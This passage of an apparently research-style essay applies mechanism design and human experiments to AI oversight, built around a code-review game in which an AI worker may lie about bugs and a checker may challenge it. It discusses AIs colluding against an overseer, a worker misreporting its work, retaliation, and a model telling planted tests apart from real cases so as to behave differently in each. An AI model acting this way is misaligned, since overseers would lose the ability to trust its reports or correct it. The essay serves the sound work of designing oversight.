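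Such a device specifies what a player will do and whom it will tell its private information, depending on the other players' devices. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that players can then reach any outcome that gives each of them at least what it could secure if the others punished it. Players don't need an incentive to report honestly, because disclosure is verifiable and so can't be false. Players who don't accept the agreement learn nothing, which helps the others punish them.

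The devices are meant to help players cooperate, but they would also help AIs collude against an overseer. Collusion-proof designs rely on colluders finding it hard to trust one another's reports, and verifiable disclosure removes that difficulty. DiGiovanni and Clifton said that the AI systems of 2023 lacked these abilities, and treated the abilities as an upper limit on what cooperation might achieve.

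### When everyone would rather drop the penalty

A penalty can also fail because the people who set it agree to drop it later. *Implementation and Renegotiation* (Maskin and Moore, 1999) models this with a function h. If the mechanism prescribes outcome a in state θ, the players renegotiate it to h(a, θ). The players can all predict h(a, θ), no alternative would be better for everyone, and nobody is worse off than under a. The designer has to make sure the outcomes after renegotiation are the intended ones.

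With two players, the difficulty is knowing whom to punish when their announcements conflict. Suppose player 1 announces φ and player 2 announces θ, and the mechanism prescribes b. The true state could be either one, so b must satisfy

f(θ) R₁(θ) h(b, θ) and f(φ) R₂(φ) h(b, φ).

In words, player 1 must not gain from falsely announcing φ in state θ, and player 2 must not gain from falsely announcing θ in state φ. Maskin and Moore prove that this condition is necessary for every pair of states, whichever refinement of Nash equilibrium the designer uses. It is also sufficient if the players are risk-neutral and can transfer money.

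Their main example shows how costly this can be. A seller can make an investment that raises a good's value to the buyer, but no court can verify whether it did. Suppose the investment costs 6 and raises the value from 10 to 20, so it is worth making. A contract could set a price of 19 and let the buyer refuse the good, so that the seller would be paid only if it had invested. But the buyer can refuse anyway and then bargain for a lower price. If they split the gains equally, the price is 10 with the investment and 5 without it. Investing raises the price by only 5, which is less than the investment costs, so the seller doesn't invest.

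No other contract solves the problem. By the two conditions above, the price can't rise by more than the renegotiated payment under b. That payment changes only when b prescribes no trade, and then by half the increase in value. So no contract can give the seller more than half of the 10 that the seller creates.

A third party can restore the seller's incentive to invest by receiving money that would otherwise stay with the buyer and seller. The seller announces the value, and the buyer can challenge an announcement of 20 by refusing the good and paying the third party 12.5. The buyer and seller then bargain over the good as before. If the value is 20, challenging costs the buyer 2.5 overall, so it accepts the price of 20. If the value is 10, the buyer loses 7.5 by challenging and 10 by accepting, so it challenges. The seller then gets 5 instead of the 10 it would have got by telling the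 truth. The seller therefore announces the true value, and it invests because the price is 10 higher when the value is 20.

Maskin and Moore show that with three or more players, the central requirement is a preference reversal that survives renegotiation. But a third party may collude with one of the others, and Maskin and Moore note that economists disagree about whether a contract can prevent this. Watson (2002) proposed another way around their limits, using "non-forcing" contracts. Serrano (2004), in *On Watson's Non-Forcing Contracts and Renegotiation*, finds that under full implementation these contracts fail exactly when they go beyond Maskin and Moore's limits, because undesirable equilibria appear.

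### Renegotiating in code review

In the code-review game, lying becomes profitable if a worker caught lying can bargain for more than the 2 it gets for honesty. Dropping the worker's fine isn't enough by itself. Suppose repairing the bug is worth 8 to the overseer and only this worker can do it. If they drop the fine and split the 8 equally, the worker gets 4, so it has a reason to lie even if it knows it will be challenged.

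Renegotiation can also remove the preference reversal. Accepting the test bet is supposed to show that the worker's code is safe. Once the worker accepts, the overseer has no reason to run the expensive test and could instead pay the worker 4, the bet's average value for safe code. But if the worker expects this, it will also accept the bet when its code is buggy, because −6 is better than −10. The checker would then lose 3 by challenging, so it stops challenging.

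Maskin and Moore consider ineffective punishment the more serious problem in their examples. In code review, losing the test may be worse, because without it the worker's preferences are the same whether the code is safe or buggy. The overseer therefore has to commit to running a test even when it thinks it already knows the result.

### Will the overseer carry out its threats?

Automating the test and the penalty would leave no time to renegotiate. Maskin and Moore use the same idea when players are risk-averse, punishing them with random payments that take effect immediately. The two economists disagree about whether this would be practical in real contracts. It seems easier in AI training, where a program can run the test, lower the reward and update the model without asking anyone.

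But automation binds the developer only while the developer leaves the program unchanged. The developer may reduce a penalty before the next training run if the penalty makes the model less useful. In Li and colleagues' role-playing experiments, training against deception lowered the models' task scores. The developer could strengthen the commitment by giving an outside body control over changes to the tests and penalties, though that body could then join a side deal.

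Withdrawing a deployed system is harder to automate and costs the overseer more. Suppose a company earns 50 a month from its worker and threatens to withdraw it for a month after a lie that caused 20 of damage. Carrying out the threat would cost another 50 without undoing the damage, so it makes sense only if it prevents at least 50 of later harm. Otherwise, the threat is no more credible than the incumbent firm's plan to fight a new entrant.

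*Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) studies this problem in continuing relationships. If punishing one player hurts the others, they may all agree to resume cooperation instead. Farrell and Maskin show that in many games this strictly limits how much cooperation the threat of punishment can sustain. An overseer that relies on one AI system every day faces the same problem.

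Baliga and Sjöström argue in *Contracting with Third Parties* that renegotiation isn't an issue for fines paid by one party to another, because the recipient has no reason to give up the money. An overseer could imitate this by giving a dishonest worker's tasks to another AI. If the replacement is nearly as good, the overseer loses little by carrying out the threat, which makes it more credible. However, an AI that gains tasks when the worker is punished shouldn't also decide whether the worker lied.

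## Whether people and AI systems play the predicted equilibrium

Even if nobody makes a side deal or drops a penalty, a multi-stage mechanism works only if the players reason as the theory assumes. In the three-stage code-review game, a worker with safe code has to trust the checker not to challenge it. The checker has to trust that a challenged worker would accept the test bet when the code is safe and decline it when the code is buggy.

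That second kind of trust is harder to justify after a lie. A worker that has called buggy code safe has already acted against the theory's prediction. The checker gains 3 if this worker declines the bet and loses 3 if it accepts, so it should challenge only if it thinks the worker will probably decline. Under subgame perfection, the checker should expect sensible play from here on, despite the lie. But the checker could conclude that the worker doesn't understand the game.

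### Long chains of reasoning

Abreu and Matsushima's one-stage mechanisms can require a lot of reasoning, because they may break one decision into many small ones. Sefton and Yavaş (1996), in *Abreu–Matsushima Mechanisms*, tested this with a game in which two players choose red or blue. Each gets 480 if both choose red, 240 if both choose blue, and nothing if they differ. The mechanism is meant to make both choose blue, the outcome they like less. An overseer has a similar task when two AIs would both gain by hiding a bug.

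Each player submits a sequence of choices at once, and the payoffs are divided equally among the places in the sequence. The player whose first red comes earlier pays a fine of 90, and both pay if their first reds are in the same place. With twelve places, a matching pair of reds is worth only 40, so starting with red is a mistake whatever the other player does. If both players know this, putting the first red in the second place is also a mistake. The same reasoning rules out red in each later place, leaving only twelve blues. With four places, a matching pair of reds is worth 120, which is more than the fine, so the first step of this reasoning fails and all-blue is one of many equilibria.

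Ninety people took part, 30 each with sequences of four, eight and twelve places. They played 14 paid rounds, with a new partner each round. In the last seven rounds, only about one in thirty of the sequences with eight or twelve places was all blue. With four places, where the theory makes no firm prediction, 29 of the 30 players chose all blue in the last round. This seems to be because people chose three or four blues before switching to red, however long the sequence was.

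In a second experiment with another 90 people, blue was better for both players but riskier. All-blue sequences were more common with twelve places (38 per cent) than in the first experiment, but with eight places they had disappeared by the last round.

Jacob Glazer and Motty Perry proposed a sequential version, in which players take turns and can reason back from the last move. *Implementation by Iterative Dominance and Backward Induction* (Katok, Sefton and Yavas, 2002) compared it with the simultaneous version, using 174 students and sequences of ten rounds. The predicted outcome occurred in 10 per cent of the sequential games and 15 per cent of the simultaneous ones. By the last round, the figures had risen to 18 and 30 per cent. Most of the differences between the versions were not statistically significant, but taking turns clearly didn't make players reach the predicted outcome reliably.

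The students were not playing carelessly. In the sequential version, 98 per cent of second movers avoided a final choice that was bad for them whatever had happened before. They took the first step of the argument but not the rest. Katok and colleagues also cite Robert Rosenthal's point that a small chance of a mistake can compound in a long game. If each of 20 moves has a 2 per cent chance of going wrong, about a third of games will contain at least one mistake.

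The code-review designs need only two or three steps of reasoning, so these results are mainly a warning against longer ones.

### Buyers who are afraid to tell the truth

Aghion and colleagues tested a three-stage challenge mechanism with 348 students in Melbourne. A buyer gets a good worth 70 (high) or 20 (low) and announces its value. If the seller doesn't challenge the announcement, the buyer pays half the announced value. If the seller does, the buyer pays a fine of 25 and can then buy the good for 75 if the announcement was "high" or 25 if it was "low". The seller receives the price and the fine if the buyer accepts, and pays 25 if the buyer refuses.

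If the good is worth 70 and the buyer responds to a challenge in its own best interest, its payoffs are as follows.

| | Seller doesn't challenge | Seller challenges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buyer announces "high" | 35 | −25 |
| Buyer announces "low" | 60 | 20 |

The seller gains by challenging a lie and loses by challenging the truth, so the buyer should tell the truth and get 35.

Each student played ten rounds in which both players knew the good's value and ten in which they had slightly unreliable signals. When they knew the value, the later stages worked almost as predicted. Sellers challenged 93 per cent of lies and 4 per cent of honest "high" announcements, and buyers accepted more than 90 per cent of the offers that followed a challenged lie. But buyers with a high-value good lied 31 per cent of the time, and about a quarter of the time even in the last few rounds.

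In a follow-up with 90 people, Aghion and colleagues paid buyers for accurate predictions of what sellers would do. On average, buyers expected sellers to challenge 30 per cent of honest "high" announcements and 59 per cent of lies. The actual figures were 9 and 85 per cent. At the actual rates, a buyer could expect to earn about 29.5 from honesty and 26 from lying. At the rates buyers expected, honesty would earn only about 17 and lying 37. A buyer who thinks the seller has more than a one in four chance of challenging an honest announcement does better to lie, even if the seller is certain to challenge the lie.

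Most honest announcements also came from buyers whose stated beliefs made lying look more profitable. Aghion and colleagues conclude that much of the honesty came from a preference for telling the truth, not from the mechanism, though they caution that errors in measuring beliefs could affect this result. If their conclusion is right, the mechanism would do worse with players who have the same beliefs but care only about their payoffs, and an overseer can't assume that an AI prefers to tell the truth.

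Some buyers kept this fear even after gaining experience. About a quarter of the buyers in the follow-up lied in all of the last ten rounds and in at least 90 per cent of rounds overall, and they told nearly two-thirds of the lies. A buyer who always lies never sees how sellers respond to an honest "high". Game theorists call such a stable pattern a self-confirming equilibrium, because nothing the player sees contradicts the player's mistaken belief.

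To test whether fear was the cause, the researchers ran sessions with another 82 people in which sellers couldn't challenge a "high" announcement. Lying fell by about 16 percentage points when the players knew the good's value. It fell to 7 per cent among players who had already completed the noisy rounds.

The code-review game has part of this protection, because the checker can't challenge a report of "buggy". But a worker with safe code still does better by reporting "buggy" if it estimates the chance of a false challenge at more than one in three. The average buyer estimated that chance at 30 per cent, just below the limit.

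### What unreliable signals added

In the noisy rounds, each player's signal was right 95 or 90 per cent of the time, so consistent honesty was no longer an equilibrium. If everyone were honest, a challenged buyer with a low signal would infer that the seller had a high one. Since the two conflicting signals are equally reliable, the buyer would expect the good to be worth 45 and would accept the offer at 25. A seller could exploit this by challenging even after a low signal.

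| Signals | Buyers with a high signal who lied | Sellers with a high signal who challenged a "low" | Sellers with a low signal who challenged a "low" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always right | 30.8% | 93.4% | 4.8% |
| Right 95% of the time | 45.9% | 85.2% | 20.7% |
| Right 90% of the time | 52.2% | 88.6% | 18.8% |

The rise in false challenges and the buyers' response to them both fit the theory. After a false challenge, buyers with a low signal accepted 28 to 30 per cent of offers, compared with 2 per cent when signals were always right.

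The extra lies are harder to explain by private information alone. In the mixed equilibrium that Aghion and colleagues calculate for players who care only about money, sellers make some false challenges but buyers never lie. Lying also remained unprofitable given how often sellers actually challenged. But with noisy signals, buyers expected fewer challenges to lies and more challenges to the truth. Private information therefore seems to have increased lying partly by making people trust one another less.

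Very little noise in the signals was enough to make buyers lie. When signals were right 99 per cent of the time, buyers lied about as often as in comparable sessions with 95 per cent accuracy, although sellers made only half as many false challenges. Removing challenges to "high" announcements didn't stop the lying. With signals that were right 90 per cent of the time, even experienced buyers lied 27 per cent of the time.

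A mechanism may work better if players have to guess less about what others will do. Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023) tested their simultaneous-report mechanism in an experiment, and it performed well at inducing honesty both with and without complete information. In the code-review version of that mechanism, the checker's best report doesn't depend on what it expects the worker to say.

### Punishing the challenger

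Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, found that large fines lead people to retaliate against justified challenges. In theory, the fine can't affect what a challenged player does next, because the player pays it either way. A buyer caught lying can retaliate by refusing the offer, which also hurts the seller. Sellers who expect retaliation have less reason to challenge, so lying becomes safer. Fehr and colleagues used a model that includes the motive to retaliate to design a more robust mechanism, which achieved high rates of truth-telling.

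Aghion and colleagues report estimates, from an earlier version of that study, that people would pay between $0.17 and $0.46 to destroy $1 of a challenger's earnings. In their own experiment, they set the payoffs so that retaliation would cost more than this, at $0.60 per dollar destroyed. The higher cost probably helps explain why buyers accepted so many offers after a justified challenge, and it means the 31 per cent lying rate was not mainly due to retaliation.

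In code review, a worker caught lying can retaliate by accepting the bet. The worker then loses 3 and the checker loses 6, so the worker loses 0.5 per unit of damage, only slightly above the range for people. If the overseer raised the bet's stakes from 5 to 8, a worker with buggy code would lose 4.8 by accepting, or 0.8 per unit of damage. A worker with safe code would still accept.

An AI trained only to increase its own reward has no obvious reason to retaliate. But a language model first learns from human writing, which contains many examples of revenge, so an overseer should check whether it retaliates.

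### Testing an AI's moves one by one

All of these experiments used people, so their error rates aren't estimates for AI systems. A language model might follow a twelve-step argument more reliably than a student, yet still expect the other player to make mistakes. The experiments in which researchers trained solvers, monitors and debaters show that models adapt to rewards, but not that they reason backwards from the end of a game.

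An overseer can place copies of an AI at each decision in the game and record what they do, which would be difficult with a person. Given the payoffs in the three-stage game, a challenged worker should decline the bet more than half the time when its code is buggy and accept it more than half the time when its code is safe. The checker should challenge more than a quarter of lies and fewer than a third of honest reports of "safe".

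These tests should vary the wording, because a small change in behaviour near one of these limits can reverse another player's incentives. Suppose a worker with buggy code accepts the bet 40 per cent of the time under one description and 60 per cent under another. Challenging a lie is then worth 0.6 to the checker on average under the first description and −0.6 under the second.

The overseer could also explain to the AIs why honesty is in their interest, as Abreu and Matsushima suggested for their own mechanism. Sefton and Yavaş point out that an explanation works only if each player believes the others are convinced too. In code review, the checker would have to believe that the worker has understood the bet, even after seeing the worker lie.

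### Decisions that training rarely reaches

Trial-and-error training adjusts an AI's choices according to the rewards that follow them, so it teaches the AI nothing directly about situations that don't occur. In the intended equilibrium of the code-review game, the worker never lies and the checker never challenges. The AIs therefore get less practice at responding to lies and challenges as the mechanism works better, even though the mechanism depends on those responses.

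Suppose one piece of code in five is buggy, the worker lies about one bug in a thousand, and the checker challenges 90 per cent of those lies. A worker with buggy code then has to choose whether to accept the bet in only 180 of a million tasks, and in none if the worker never lies.

The AI's behaviour in those situations can still change. A language model uses the same parameters for many kinds of decision, so training on other tasks may alter how it would respond to a challenge, and the rewards would not correct the change.

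Some of this drift corrects itself. Suppose the checker becomes less willing to challenge, but the worker would still decline the bet when its code is buggy. Lying eventually gives the worker a higher payoff than honesty, so it starts to lie. The checker then learns that challenging raises its own payoff and challenges more often, which makes honesty the worker's better choice again.

If the worker's response to a challenge has drifted too, the same process can make things worse. Let a be the probability that a worker with buggy code accepts the bet after a challenge, and c the probability that the checker challenges a lie. A simple model of gradual learning, called replicator dynamics, changes the probability p of an option at a rate of p(1 − p) times its average advantage. For each lie, the two probabilities therefore change at the rates

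a′ = −3c × a(1 − a)

c′ = (3 − 6a) × c(1 − c).

The first rate contains c because the worker learns about the bet only when the checker challenges. The second is negative when a is above 1/2, because most challenges then lose money. Together, the equations keep the quantity

a(1 − a)/(1 − c)

constant. If a starts at 90 per cent and c at 20 per cent, this quantity is 0.1125. As the checker stops challenging, c falls to 0, and a falls only as far as 87 per cent. The worker has begun to learn that accepting the bet is a mistake, but the lessons end before it has changed its behaviour enough.

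The worker now lies about every bug, and the checker does not challenge the lies. This is close to the Nash equilibrium that subgame perfection ruled out, but it can last in this model because the worker learns only from challenges that happen.

Real training is more complicated, and an AI that understands the rules may work out the right response without practice. People in the buyer-seller experiment responded sensibly to most challenges even though each played only a few rounds. But an overseer that relies on an AI to reason this way has to test whether it does.

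### Practising the missing moves

The most direct remedy is to start some training tasks in the middle of the game. The overseer can plant a known bug, report "safe" on the worker's behalf, and issue a challenge. The worker then chooses whether to accept the bet and receives the usual reward. If one task in a hundred starts this way, a million tasks give the worker 10,000 chances to learn this choice instead of 180.

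The overseer should train the last decision first, for the same reason that backward induction starts there. If the checker practises against a worker that usually accepts the bet when its code is buggy, the checker will learn not to challenge lies. Once the worker reliably declines such bets, the overseer can start other tasks just before the checker's decision, with a false report already in place. The overseer then has to continue some of this practice, since later training could undo its effect.

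Another option is to make each AI take every move at least occasionally. This is a practical version of the small mistakes that sequential equilibrium uses to define beliefs. For example, if the overseer forces a challenge to 2 per cent of honest "safe" reports, a worker with safe code gets regular practice at accepting the bet. Its average payoff falls only from 6 to 5.76, so it still has a good reason to report honestly. When 80 per cent of code is safe, this adds 16 tests per thousand pieces of code. These challenges don't teach a worker what to do after a lie, so the overseer still needs the planted bugs.

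Some designs provide part of this practice on their own. In the simultaneous-report version of code review, the checker's occasional mistakes cause disputes even when both AIs are honest, so the worker keeps practising the bet with both safe and buggy code. But it doesn't practise the bet after lying, and it could learn to respond differently in that case.

Planted situations may also fail to teach what the overseer intends. A worker that chose to lie may have explained why in its written reasoning, whereas a worker that finds a false report already entered has no such explanation. If the AI can tell the two situations apart, it can learn to decline the bet in planted situations and accept it after its own lies. The overseer can make planted situations more realistic by starting them from records of lies the AI told earlier in training, but the AI produces fewer new lies as it becomes more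 honest.
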